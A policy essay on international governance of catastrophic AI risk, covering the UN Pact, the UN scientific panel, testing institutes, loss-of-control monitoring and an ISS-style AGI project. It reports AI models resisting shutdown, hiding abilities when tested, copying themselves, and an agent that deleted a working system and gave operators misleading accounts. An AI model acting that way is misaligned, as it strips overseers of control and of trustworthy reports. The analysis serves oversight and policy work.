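The Pact upholds the Secretary-General's existing role in convening governments, coordinating international organizations and involving others in a crisis. The Irish Examiner's *UN General Assembly approves Pact for the Future* quotes Guterres as saying that the Pact included measures "to mount an immediate and co-ordinated response to complex shocks". This overstates what is only a request to consider approaches.

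UN DESA's *Pact for the Future* reports that Russia, Iran, North Korea and Syria were among the countries behind a last-minute amendment to the Pact opposing intervention in any matter of national sovereignty. The General Assembly set the amendment aside by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 22 September 2024* (2024), and then adopted the Pact by consensus.

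Progress since then has been slow. *Action 54(a)*, a United Nations page that tracks this part of the Pact, says officials formed an internal team and wrote a short paper in 2025, and planned to consult governments at the end of that year. The UN had promised to finish its operating procedures by December 2025, but the page does not list any.

### The Global Risk Report

That promise appeared in the United Nations' *Global Risk Report* (2024), published in July 2025. The report is based on an online survey from early 2024, with 1,111 usable responses from 136 countries. Governments supplied 83 of the responses, and most of the others came from risk experts and civil society groups. Nearly half of the respondents were from Europe and North America.

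Respondents rated 28 risks from 1 to 7, first for how likely each was to harm a large portion of humanity by 2050 and then for how severe the harm would be. The report combined the two ratings into a score for importance. Each person also rated how well international institutions could identify, reduce and mitigate five of the risks, which the survey assigned at random. Each risk therefore received about 200 ratings for preparedness at most. These are some of the results:

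| Risk | Rank for importance | Importance | Preparedness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inaction on climate change | 1 | 37.2 | 4.8 |
| Large-scale pollution | 2 | 36.0 | 4.6 |
| Misinformation and disinformation | 3 | 35.4 | 4.0 |
| New pandemic | 12 | 32.1 | 4.2 |
| Breakdown in cybersecurity | 14 | 31.7 | 3.9 |
| Weapons of mass destruction | 16 | 31.1 | 4.2 |
| AI and other frontier technologies | 17 | 31.0 | 4.1 |
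| Space-based event | 28 | 23.4 | 3.6 |

The report identifies 11 risks as both important and poorly prepared for, including misinformation, pandemics, cybersecurity and AI. Oddly, large-scale war is not among them, even though respondents considered it slightly more important than "biorisks", which are on the list, and gave both the same score for preparedness.

The survey is a poor guide to existential risk. Its severity scale stops at 7, so a respondent could give the same rating to human extinction and a terrible economic depression. Rising inequality came fifth for importance, well ahead of weapons of mass destruction. The preparedness scores also reflect how much respondents knew. Space-based events, which include asteroid impacts and solar storms, got the lowest score less than a year before the asteroid network handled 2024 YR4 smoothly.

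But the survey does show what governments and experts might support. Asked when each risk would do significant harm, 42 percent of respondents said that AI and other frontier technologies would do so within one to seven years, a larger share than for any other risk.

### An AI-driven attack on 40 countries

Suppose an AI agent starts breaking into power grids, hospitals and payment systems. It copies itself onto the machines it captures and changes its methods whenever defenders block it. Within a day it has disrupted services in 40 countries, and nobody knows who released it.

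It is unclear whether this would count as a complex global shock. Forty countries are about a fifth of the UN's members, and the Pact does not define what proportion is "significant". If a government turned out to be responsible, some states might call the attack an armed conflict, which is not by itself a complex global shock. But the classification would make little legal difference, because the Pact attaches no new powers to it.

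The first 72 hours might go like this:

1. **Day one.** Companies and national cybersecurity agencies do nearly all the work. No worldwide treaty requires a government to report a cyberattack, although the UN keeps a voluntary directory of national contacts. The Secretary-General can telephone leaders and ask UN agencies to work together. Under Article 99 of the UN Charter, he can also bring the attack to the attention of the Security Council.
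2. **Day two.** He can invite governments, AI developers and cloud companies to an emergency meeting, but any of them can decline. If the Security Council decides that the attack threatens international peace, it can order every member state to act. Article 41 of the Charter even mentions cutting off communications. An order needs nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member.
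3. **Day three.** If there is a veto, any nine Council members or a majority of the General Assembly can call an emergency session of the Assembly, which can meet within 24 hours. It can recommend measures but cannot make them compulsory.

Without the Security Council, nobody at the UN can make a company shut down a model, make a government disconnect a data center, demand the computer logs that might show where the attack began, or send investigators into a country that refuses them. Even an order from the Council would bind only governments, which would then have to use their own laws to make companies comply.

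These meetings could easily come too late. If the number of captured machines doubled every six hours, it would double 12 times in 72 hours, and 1,000 machines would become about 4 million.

The WannaCry worm, a simpler attack, gives some idea of who would respond first. In May 2017, it hit computers in about 150 countries within days and disrupted British hospitals. A security researcher stopped most of its spread by registering a web address he had found in its code. The United States did not publicly blame North Korea until seven months later, so a response that depended on knowing the culprit would have been delayed for months.

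The platform proposed in 2023 might have saved a day or two of organizing, since its staff would have been on call. It would have been more useful in the following weeks, when poor countries needed medicine, fuel and working payment systems. But it could not have ordered anyone to act. Its power to convene would help in a disaster that unfolds over months but do little against one that could end humanity in days.

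### The Security Council's veto

The Security Council can act when its permanent members agree. In 2014 it unanimously declared the Ebola outbreak in West Africa a threat to international peace. But it did not pass its first resolution on COVID-19 until July 1, 2020, more than three months after the WHO described the disease as a pandemic. The delay was largely because the United States and China disagreed about whether to mention the WHO. Agreeing on a response to an AI emergency could be even harder, because those two countries have the leading AI companies and either could veto an investigation of its own companies.

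In the Pact, governments promise to "intensify efforts" to agree on the future of the veto, including possible limits. But amending the UN Charter requires ratification by all five permanent members, so any one of them can block changes to its veto. The Pact also supports emergency sessions of the Assembly and a 2022 rule under which the Assembly debates every veto. A debate may embarrass the country that cast the veto, but it does not overturn the veto.

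The platform's defenders can reply that it could deliver aid or share expertise without a Security Council vote, so there would be nothing to veto. The Stimson Center (2024), an American think tank, says the Secretary-General would direct the platform, releasing existing resources and dividing the work among a wider group than governments and UN agencies. But the platform avoids the veto only because it can't compel anyone, so it doesn't help if a government or company has to be forced to stop something.

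### Sovereignty

Governments had some reason to be wary of the original plan. It would have let a single official decide, without a vote by member states, what counted as a global emergency and how long it lasted.

The United Nations' brief anticipates this objection, stating that each government would keep the main responsibility for people in its own territory and that the Secretary-General would regularly report to the Assembly. Since the platform could not make anyone take part, fears of a UN takeover were probably exaggerated. The Quaker UN Office (2023) supported the platform but had a different objection, that the brief did not discuss how responding to a shock could also help to build peace.

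Chatham House, a British think tank, doubts that the UN can do much about AI. It argues that the organization generally cannot override governments on technology, lacks the necessary speed and technical skill, and tends to weaken agreements so that everyone will accept them. It thinks lasting rules for AI may come only in response to a crisis. If so, the case for agreeing on emergency procedures now is stronger, because governments would otherwise have to invent them during the crisis.

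### Money and a successor to Guterres

The United States must pay 22 percent of the UN's regular budget and China about 20 percent, so the UN soon runs short of cash if either pays late. *High-Level Week Is Over, Now the Real Work Begins* (Center on International Cooperation, September 2026) listed the strained budget among the main problems facing the new session of the General Assembly. The platform was supposed to start with existing funds and borrow its staff from other agencies, which is harder when agencies such as the WHO are making deep cuts.

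In March 2025, Guterres treated the UN's funding problems as a reason for reform, saying that work to make the organization more efficient must continue "especially in light of the funding challenges we face" (UN News, *Pact for the Future*, 2025). A set of procedures is also much cheaper than a permanent agency. In the UN's survey, respondents named weak governance or coordination as a barrier 1,568 times, compared with 640 times for inadequate funding. However, a list of experts would be of little use if the agencies had laid off the people on it.

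It is also uncertain who will be in charge. Guterres's term ends on December 31, 2026, and the Security Council has to recommend a successor before the General Assembly can appoint one. Deen (2026) reports in *Come January, Will the UN Remain Virtually Headless?* that the Council was still deadlocked on November 30 after ten straw polls. Diplomats were discussing whether Guterres or his deputy, Amina Mohammed, should fill in.

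Any permanent member of the Security Council can veto a candidate for Secretary-General. CIVICUS's *UN* (2026), an analysis by an alliance of civil society groups, describes candidates playing down human rights so that powerful states would not block them. A Secretary-General chosen this way might hesitate to call an emergency meeting about an American or Chinese AI system, even though the Pact leaves that decision to them.

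## Scientific panels, summits and testing bodies for AI

In an AI emergency, the UN could convene governments and companies but could rarely compel them. Researchers have therefore proposed institutions specifically for AI. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) outlines four, each with precedents in other fields. Researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities helped write the paper.

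| Proposed body | Its job | Precedent | Closest equivalent in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commission on Frontier AI | Establish what experts agree on about AI's risks and benefits | The UN's climate panel | A UN scientific panel and the International AI Safety Report |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set safety standards, help countries apply them and perhaps check compliance | The UN's civil aviation agency, the IAEA | None worldwide, though the EU has binding rules for its own market |
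| Frontier AI Collaborative | Buy or build advanced AI and give poorer countries access | Gavi, the vaccine alliance | None, though Guterres has proposed a global fund for AI |
| AI Safety Project | Give leading researchers the compute and models to work on safety | CERN, the European physics laboratory | A network of government institutes that run some tests together |

Only the commission exists in a recognizable form. It was also the easiest to create, since a government can support a scientific panel without changing its laws.

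A governance organization would need a way to make countries join. Ho and colleagues suggest borrowing one from aviation, where states can close their airspace to flights from countries that lack the aviation agency's certification. States could likewise refuse AI imports from uncertified countries. This would put more pressure on a country whose AI companies depend on foreign customers than on one with a huge market at home.

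The other two bodies also have problems. A collaborative that gave many countries access to powerful AI might spread dangerous capabilities. A safety project might struggle to get access to companies' models and could draw safety researchers away from the companies where they are most needed.

Ho and colleagues had doubts even about the commission, because research on the risks of advanced AI was thin and they feared that a body with members from every region would struggle to reach a scientific consensus. They thought less formal panels might keep up with the field better. Governments have since tried both formal and less formal bodies.

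### The UN's scientific panel

In the Pact for the Future, governments agreed to create an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The UN General Assembly set the panel's rules in August 2025, when it adopted *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) without a vote. The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. They must publish a "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report each year and can add shorter briefs on particular topics.

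Under its rules, the panel summarizes existing research and has no mandate to test models itself. It cannot consider military AI, and the rules give it no power to demand information from companies or governments.

Guterres chose the 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates after three UN bodies had reviewed them, according to the Inquirer. No more than two members can share a nationality or an employer. The United States and China have only four members between them, which makes it harder to dismiss the panel as a mouthpiece for either country. It also means that few members come from the two countries whose companies develop almost all the leading general-purpose models.

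The UN General Assembly appointed the members of its artificial intelligence panel in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports that the American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate, while Ukraine's delegate objected that the Russian member had links to a state-owned bank. Britain supported the panel but urged its members to publish rules for weighing evidence and handling disagreements. The request was sensible because outsiders will want to know whether a cautious sentence reflects weak evidence or a compromise.

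### What the panel found on catastrophic harm

The panel first met in March 2026 and published its first findings on July 1 in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), which lists 386 references. By comparison, 234 scientists drew on 14,000 papers to write a recent assessment by the UN's climate panel, according to Ho and colleagues. A fuller report on AI is due in 2027.

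The panel warns that AI's capabilities are improving much faster than the methods for managing its risks, and that this gap "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". It describes two main ways this could happen. People with little expertise might use AI to do enormous harm, or AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, might escape human control.

The evidence is strongest for cyberattacks, because it comes from real software. One AI model found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The makers of the Firefox browser fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025, and 423 in April 2026 with the help of advanced models. The same skill would help an attacker, although shutting down a country's hospitals would take more than finding a flaw.

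The evidence on loss of control comes largely from laboratories. In some experiments, models broke their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The panel also reports that models are getting better at recognizing tests and can hide their abilities. The results are therefore hard to interpret, because a model that misbehaves in an artificial scenario might not do so in ordinary use, and one that behaves well might have recognized the test. The panel concludes that nobody has a reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems.

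The evidence is weakest for engineered pathogens. Studies show that AI is reducing the expertise needed to make them, but the panel says the size of this risk remains poorly understood. The panel's mandate also excludes military programs, so it would not cover a secret state program like the Soviet Union's.

The panel does not estimate the likelihood of catastrophes or grade their severity. "Catastrophic" could therefore mean a very costly cyberattack or the end of humanity, which call for different levels of precaution. Its co-chairs were a little more specific when they presented the findings. Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel laureate, spoke of risks "to our species", according to the United Nations (2026). Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, said that science could not guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm. This does not show that such harm is likely,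 but aviation regulators require manufacturers to provide evidence that an aircraft is safe without waiting for proof that it is dangerous.

Much of the evidence on AI belongs to the companies that build it. The panel notes that developers largely design the safety tests for their own models and that government experts mainly see the results that developers choose to share. It concludes that in most of the world, confidence in a model's safety depends largely on the developer's goodwill.

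### The International AI Safety Report

The earlier, less formal body began after the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, when the British government commissioned a scientific review of advanced AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the review's second edition, and its secretariat is in Britain's AI Security Institute. More than 30 countries and international organizations, including China, nominated advisers, but the United States does not appear on the published list.

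| | UN panel | International AI Safety Report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Origin | A General Assembly resolution | The Bletchley summit |
| Authors | 40 members whom the Assembly appointed | A chair and more than 30 writers |
| Subject | The benefits and risks of all non-military AI | New risks from the most capable general-purpose AI |
| Can it recommend policies? | No | No |
| Can it compel disclosure? | No | No |

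The safety report has a narrower subject, which leaves it more room for catastrophic risks than the UN panel had. In its first few months, the panel also had to cover schools, farming, jobs and the survival of minority languages. But it has a stronger claim to speak to every government, because 117 of them voted for its members.

Both groups describe an "evidence dilemma". Governments that wait for conclusive evidence about AI may get it too late. Bengio and colleagues also stress that governments acting too early may commit themselves to rules that do not work.

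The safety report and the UN panel differ in emphasis on loss of control. In the February 2026 safety report, Bengio and colleagues wrote that current systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control permanently, though they were improving in relevant areas. In July, the UN panel gave no such reassurance and warned that the risk grows significantly as people give AI agents more freedom to act. The safety report used evidence from before December 2025, so newer models may explain part of the difference.

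Agreement between the UN panel and the safety report is weaker confirmation than it looks. Bengio leads one and co-chairs the other, and the panel repeatedly cites the report, including for its point about developers' goodwill. By contrast, the three centers that tracked the asteroid 2024 YR4 worked independently, so if one had made an error, its results would probably have differed from the others'.

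Neither project can trigger action, whereas the WHO's emergency committee can at least advise the organization's director-general to declare an emergency. If a panel found overwhelming evidence that a particular AI model was dangerous, it could describe that evidence, but it would break its own rules if it told governments to stop the model's release.

### What governments test together

Governments have also set up institutes that test AI models. A network of these institutes started in 2024, and its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China, which has most of the leading developers outside the United States, is not a member.

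In December 2025, the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made Britain its coordinator. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) reports that the change reflects a new focus on testing methods.

The network has tried out some of these methods in joint exercises. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) describes one in which members checked how well models follow safety rules in different languages. A safeguard that works in English may fail in a language with less training data. In another exercise, published in July 2025, members tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity risks (Department of Industry, Science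 and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025)). The United States is the only current member missing from both lists of participants.

These exercises are meant to improve testing and do not certify that any model is safe. Institutes that test the same model can easily get different results. One institute might let the model use more computing time, or spend weeks finding the instructions that bring out its best performance, and so discover a dangerous ability that another missed. The network completed its first guidance on such choices around its meeting in Seoul in 2026. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarizes the guidance, which covers how to choose a test, make results comparable and get a model to perform at its best.

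The French institute also advised testers with little time or money to begin by asking what decision the test will inform and which results would change that decision. For the network as a whole, the answer is often unclear, because its members are not obliged to act on any result, however alarming.

### What depends on companies' consent

Membership of the network does not give an institute the right to examine anyone's model. An institute can test an open-weight model without permission, because the developer has published the weights for anyone to download. But the results may come too late to act on, because nobody can recall the copies that other people have downloaded.

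An institute usually needs the developer's agreement to test a closed model before its release. In late 2024, the American and British institutes tested versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release with the companies' permission. A company that dislikes the results could refuse the next test.

The EU is the main exception. Under the AI Act, its AI Office can demand information from the developers of general-purpose models sold in Europe, evaluate the models and fine companies that refuse. These enforcement powers took effect in August 2026. They do not cover a model that a company never offers in Europe, such as one used only for internal research. This gap is serious if the most dangerous model is one its developer has decided not to sell.

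The depth of access also matters, because an evaluator who can only type questions and read answers may be misled if the model detects that it is being tested. The UN panel describes software that could help by examining a model's internal activity for signs of dishonesty. Outsiders could try this on a closed model only if its developer gave them access to the model's internals, which companies have commercial reasons to refuse. Some proposals for an AI treaty would go further and place evaluators inside the companies.

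### Geneva, Paris and Bridgetown

The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026, one of several international meetings that year where governments discussed AI. Estonia and El Salvador co-chaired the meeting, which was open to governments, companies and other groups. More than 30 members of the scientific panel planned to attend. UN News' *Guterres* describes it as a forum for open discussion.

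The Geneva dialogue required no commitments from participants. The General Assembly designed it as an annual meeting of at most two days, after which the co-chairs write a summary. Like the panel, it excludes military AI. It does give countries without AI companies a chance to question the panel's scientists, which they rarely get at smaller summits. At the panel's launch a few days earlier, Guterres had told governments "do not wait", according to UN News (2026), but the dialogue had no procedure for acting on that advice.

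The November 9 Paris Call for AI Safety and Security involved far fewer governments but also included companies. The Next Web reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026) that six countries, including France and Canada, signed it, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to allow outside testing "where appropriate" and to alert each other to serious incidents.

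The alerts could be useful even without legal force. If one company discovered that a model had copied itself to outside computers, the others could check their own systems the same day. But the Call set no deadlines and no common limits on risk, and its phrase "where appropriate" leaves signatories room to refuse a test. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Because this is a weakest-link problem, careful companies cannot protect the world from a careless one that stays out.

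Two weeks later, on November 23, Guterres went further at a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, and asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI's risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, November 2026). A Secretary-General can only request this, and with Guterres's term about to end, his successor would have to hold governments to the deadline.

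The UN could work towards such a framework through meetings it has already scheduled. The second Global Dialogue will take place in New York in 2027, and its co-chairs must consult governments to find "common understandings" on priorities for AI. Their conclusions will feed into a review of the UN's digital agreement during the General Assembly session that opens that September, when governments may also decide whether the panel and the dialogue continue. The timing fits Guterres's deadline, but a list of shared priorities would fall far short of independent oversight.

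### Tracking frontier models worldwide

*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) proposes a framework centered on the UN, including joint emergency measures and a worldwide mechanism for tracking frontier models. Zeng, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and Ó hÉigeartaigh, of Cambridge, led the group behind it, which worked for the World Internet Conference, an organization based in China. The contributors include employees of Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and MiniMax. It is encouraging that people at some of the companies affected were willing to help.

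Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh cite a rise in recorded AI incidents, from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024, to show how urgent the problem is. These figures are a poor guide to existential risk. Many more people used AI in 2024 and many more journalists wrote about it, so the count would have risen even if the technology had not become more dangerous. A worldwide tracker would need to measure what the most capable models can do.

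It could do this in more or less demanding ways. Ho and colleagues describe a range of options for monitoring:

- **Self-reporting.** Governments or companies declare large training runs, much as countries report their own emissions under the Paris climate agreement.
- **Checks on regulators.** International inspectors examine whether each country has good rules and enforces them, as they do for aviation and money laundering.
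- **Inspections of data centers.** Inspectors look for undeclared training, somewhat as the IAEA looks for undeclared nuclear material.

Self-reporting could start soonest, but companies could leave out whatever they wanted to hide. Inspections could reveal what they left out, but governments would worry about exposing secrets to rivals. A body tracking AI might begin with self-reporting and add checks later, as the IAEA did after inspectors discovered Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program.

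Emergency measures raise a harder problem of timing. Suppose the tracker finds that a new model can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. The developer of a closed model can switch off public access within minutes, but if the weights have already been published, no emergency measure can bring back the copies. For open-weight models, the trigger would have to apply before release, so someone would need the right to test them while they were still private.

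### Looking for AI that has escaped control

Another proposal is meant to work without companies' permission. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) asked whether investigators could detect a loss of control over AI from open-source intelligence, meaning evidence that anyone can legally collect. They interviewed 14 specialists in fields such as cybersecurity, AI safety and nuclear non-proliferation.

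Bollinger and colleagues consider two scenarios. In one, an AI agent escapes from its developer's computers and acquires money and computing power. In the other, an organization deploys an agent legitimately, and the agent gradually goes beyond what its operators intended. They think the second is more urgent to monitor because it needs no new capabilities. Their example is an Amazon coding agent that was supposed to fix a routine bug in December 2025 but instead deleted and rebuilt a working system, causing a 13-hour outage.

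Three kinds of evidence seem most promising to them:

- **Conversations that users publish.** Investigators can search these for deception or refusals to follow instructions. A British project, the Loss of Control Observatory, has already documented hundreds of incidents.
- **Internet records.** Public data on websites and servers might reveal that an AI system has made unexpected connections or copied itself.
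- **Explanations that do not match actions.** An agent might give its operators a plausible account of its work while doing much more than it admits.

The method works best on the less alarming cases. Bollinger and colleagues rate published conversations as highly feasible to monitor, but these mostly involve systems still under someone's control. They rate detecting an AI that is copying itself as hard for anyone without a regulator's access to private data.

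The most reliable signal they identify is network traffic to the few cloud companies that run the most capable models, because an agent that needs such a model has to keep sending requests to one of them. But those companies can see far more of this traffic than outside investigators can. An agent that had obtained a model's weights and enough hardware could also run the model itself and send no requests.

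False alarms would be another difficulty. Suppose that 10 out of a million AI agents are out of control. A detector that catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the rest would raise about 1,009 alarms, of which 9 would be real. The asteroid network tolerates a similar rate, but it issues very few warnings, and astronomers can usually settle each one by waiting for another observation. Waiting is riskier with an AI system that might be copying itself or hiding its activity.

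Bollinger and colleagues acknowledge that open-source intelligence cannot detect a loss of control in real time or with high confidence, and that nobody has tested their methods on a confirmed case. They still recommend building an international monitoring body now, with branches in several countries, funded by philanthropists and independent of AI companies. Government testing institutes would help it get access to confidential data. This seems worth trying, since it would be cheap compared with inspections and would not need a treaty. It would also provide some check on what companies disclose, much as radiation monitors abroad did on Soviet disclosures after the Chernobyl accident.

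### Are panels too slow?

Governments agreed to create the UN panel in September 2024, and its preliminary report appeared 21 months later. The panel cites a study which found that the length of certain software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, AI could complete tasks between 8 and 38 times as long by the time the report appeared, so a detailed statement about what AI cannot do may be wrong by the time a minister reads it.

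Most of that delay came from diplomacy. Governments took 11 months to agree on the panel's rules and almost six more to appoint its members, who then produced a report in about four and a half months. Now that the panel exists, it can publish short briefs at any time. However, its suggested topics for these include child safety, the environment, space and financial markets, but not loss of control.

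Some findings also stay useful longer than others. A test score may be out of date within weeks, but the panel's point that developers control most of the evidence will remain true until governments change the rules. Its warning that models can recognize tests will also stay useful, since it affects how later results should be read.

One reason to start with shared evidence is that governments are unlikely to accept costly limits on AI while they disagree about the danger. Ho and colleagues argue that a common view of the risks could make countries more willing to adopt safety measures. Countries also have to agree on what to measure before they can agree on a trigger. The asteroid network could set a 1 percent threshold only because astronomers had an accepted way to calculate the chance of impact.

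Governments can act before their shared evidence is complete. They signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before scientists had confirmed what was causing the ozone hole over Antarctica. The treaty's first cuts to ozone-depleting chemicals were modest, and would have been a tolerable mistake if the science had turned out differently. The treaty also required regular scientific reviews, and governments tightened its limits as the evidence improved.

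Governments could take a similar approach to AI by agreeing in advance on what each test result would require. For example, they might agree that if two independent institutes find that a model can copy itself to outside computers and resist removal, its developer must stop using it until the institutes approve a fix. Many companies already have such rules. Bengio and colleagues count 12 that published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025. But the companies choose the thresholds themselves, and most of these commitments are voluntary.

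Such an agreement would let governments postpone the argument about how dangerous AI will become, since a country that expected no model to fail the test would give up little by signing. It would still need a government willing to propose it and testers with a right of access, which only the EU has so far. The UN panel could supply the evidence for a threshold, but its rules bar it from recommending one.

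## An AGI project modelled on the International Space Station

Most testing institutes need a company's permission to test its model because the company owns it. If governments jointly built and owned the most advanced AI, they could set the rules from the start. The International Space Station is a natural precedent, because the United States and Russia have kept it running since 2000 despite serious disputes over other matters.

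Few people have proposed copying the station, however. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) discusses a "joint AI megaproject", a term "inspired by previous international scientific megaprojects", and gives the station as one of three examples. The Harnessing AI Risk Initiative's *Global Public Benefit AI Lab*, a plan for a laboratory run by a consortium of countries and companies, cites models "ranging from dam constructions to the International Space Station", but it treats the Baruch Plan as the best model. No detailed plan for AGI seems to take the station as its main model, so anyone attracted to the idea has to work out the details from the station's own agreements.

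### How the partners run the station

President Reagan ordered the station in January 1984 and invited American allies to help build and use it. They signed a first agreement in 1988, and Russia accepted an invitation to join in December 1993. Fifteen governments signed the current treaty, the *Agreement among the Government of Canada, Governments of Member States* (1998), on January 29 of that year. Crews have lived on board since November 2000, nearly 17 years after Reagan's decision.

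ESA's *International Space Station legal framework* describes three layers of agreement. The treaty sets out the principles. Below it, NASA has a memorandum with each of the other four space agencies that settles their duties, shares and management. Further arrangements between agencies cover specific tasks.

Each partner owns the modules it provides, even if someone else built them. The United States paid for and owns the station's first module, Zarya, although a Russian factory built it. Each partner also keeps legal authority over its modules and its own astronauts, so an invention made in the Japanese laboratory counts as made in Japan.

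Partners pay their own costs and try to avoid sending each other money by trading services. Europe, for example, gave up 49 percent of its laboratory, Columbus, in exchange for electricity and for transport on the American space shuttle. A partner can also sell part of its share. In 1998, the Russian Space Agency said that NASA would pay it $60 million for research time, which would help it finish its modules. Jamestown (1998) remarked that the deal would turn the Russian agency into NASA's subcontractor.

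NASA and ESA's *Memorandum of Understanding between the National Aeronautics and Space Administration* fixes the shares to a tenth of a percent:

| Partner | Laboratory space | Power and research time outside the Russian part |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 97.7% of its own, 46.7% of Europe's and Japan's | 76.6% |
| Japan | 51% of its own | 12.8% |
| Europe | 51% of its own | 8.3% |
| Canada | 2.3% of the American, European and Japanese laboratories | 2.3% |
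| Russia | 100% of its own | None |

Europe's 8.3 percent share of astronauts' time comes to about 13 hours a week. Canada has no laboratory and earns its share mainly by providing a robotic arm.

Russia is largely outside this system. It keeps all of its own laboratories and the power it generates, and under the plan for a crew of seven it would have the time of three crew members. The percentages therefore divide only part of the station, among allies. The two former enemies pooled much less, since each kept its own segment when they joined the two together.

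A board of the five agencies makes the main decisions about operating the station. It tries to reach consensus, and if it can't, the NASA chair decides. But under the memorandum between NASA and the Russian Space Agency (NASA and RSA, 1998), a partner can refuse to apply a decision to its own modules while the dispute continues, and the chair cannot settle political questions.

The partners also waive most claims against one another. If a Russian cargo ship damages the Japanese laboratory, Japan normally gets no compensation. Exceptions include deliberate misconduct, disputes over intellectual property, and claims by injured people or their families. Without the waiver, a single accident could bankrupt a contractor or lead the partners to sue each other.

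The treaty requires partners to share the data that others need to connect modules safely, but they can restrict the use of detailed designs and do not have to hand over anything that their own laws forbid them to export. Any country can leave with a year's notice. If Canada left, it would have to ensure that the United States could keep using the robotic arm, because the station depends on it.

### Why the United States invited Russia

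In June 1993, the House of Representatives approved money for the space station by 216 votes to 215. A year later, with Russia in the project, the margin was more than 100. *U.S.-Russian Cooperation in Human Space Flight* (Logsdon and Millar, 2001) describes the foreign policy motives for inviting Russia. Leon Fuerth, an adviser to Vice President Gore, called the arrangement a "partnership among equals, one of whom was in trouble". Russian rocket engineers were short of work after the Soviet Union collapsed, and American officials feared that they would sell their skills to dictatorships. The station gave them civilian jobs. It also brought Russia hard currency, showed support for President Yeltsin's reforms and let the country keep one symbol of its status as a great power.

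In an explicit trade, the United States also pledged $400 million over four years and Russia promised not to sell missile technology to developing countries for military use, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Russia to Jointly Build Space Station*. Russia also agreed to cancel an Indian order for such technology. The Independent valued that order at $400 million, so the American money roughly replaced the lost sale.

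It is hard to tell how well this worked, because nobody knows what the engineers would have done without the station. At a workshop in December 2000, specialists on Russia told Logsdon and Millar that leading Russian space companies had shifted their main focus from weapons to civilian products for Western customers. But some companies had also made deals with Iraq, Iran and India in the 1990s. NASA paid for the assessment, though it left the editors independent.

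This leverage later weakened. In 2000, Congress restricted NASA's payments to Russia for the station unless the president certified that Russia was working to stop weapons technology from reaching Iran. The Congressional Research Service's *Extending NASA’s Exemption from the Iran, North Korea, and Syria Nonproliferation Act* explains that the shuttle fleet's planned retirement made NASA more dependent on Russia. Congress first exempted NASA in 2005 so that the agency could keep buying seats on Russia's Soyuz spacecraft. A joint project may give a government influence over its partner's behavior, but using that influence can harm the project.

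### Why the partnership survived 2014 and 2022

After Russia seized Crimea in 2014, NASA suspended most of its contacts with the Russian government but exempted the station. It had little choice, because the shuttle had stopped flying in 2011 and American astronauts could only reach the station in a Soyuz, at about $70 million a seat. Dmitry Rogozin, the Russian deputy prime minister responsible for space, suggested that they use a trampoline instead, mocking their dependence on Russian spacecraft.

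Rogozin, who was running the Russian space agency when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, asked who would stop the station from falling on the United States or Europe if cooperation ended. Five weeks after the invasion, an American astronaut came home as planned in a Soyuz with two Russians. In July, Rogozin's successor announced that Russia would leave the station after 2024, but that summer the American and Russian agencies also agreed to keep carrying each other's crew members. Russia is still there, and SpacePolicyOnline's *ASAP Worries About ISS, GAO Wonders What Comes Next* reports that it has agreed to stay through 2028.

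The space station partnership probably survived Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine mainly because the two halves of the station physically depend on each other. American solar panels supply most of the power, while Russian engines raise the orbit, which atmospheric drag gradually lowers. Neither side could easily have run its half alone, and people from both countries were on board. Europe and Russia had been about to launch a Mars rover together that year, but no crew depended on that project, and Europe ended the cooperation within months of the invasion.

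### China's exclusion and the station's end

A Chinese vice minister said in 2007 that China hoped to join the International Space Station. But admitting China would have meant amending the station's treaty, which required every partner government's agreement, so the United States alone could keep China out. In 2011, Congress barred NASA from spending money on joint projects with China without specific approval. The law's sponsor cited espionage and China's treatment of its own citizens.

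Excluding China from the International Space Station may have protected some American technology, but China built its own station, Tiangong, and has sent crews there since 2021. Congress now wants to make sure that China will not be the only country with people in low orbit once the ISS is gone. An AGI project that excluded China would probably face a Chinese rival too, which would be a much bigger problem than a second space station.

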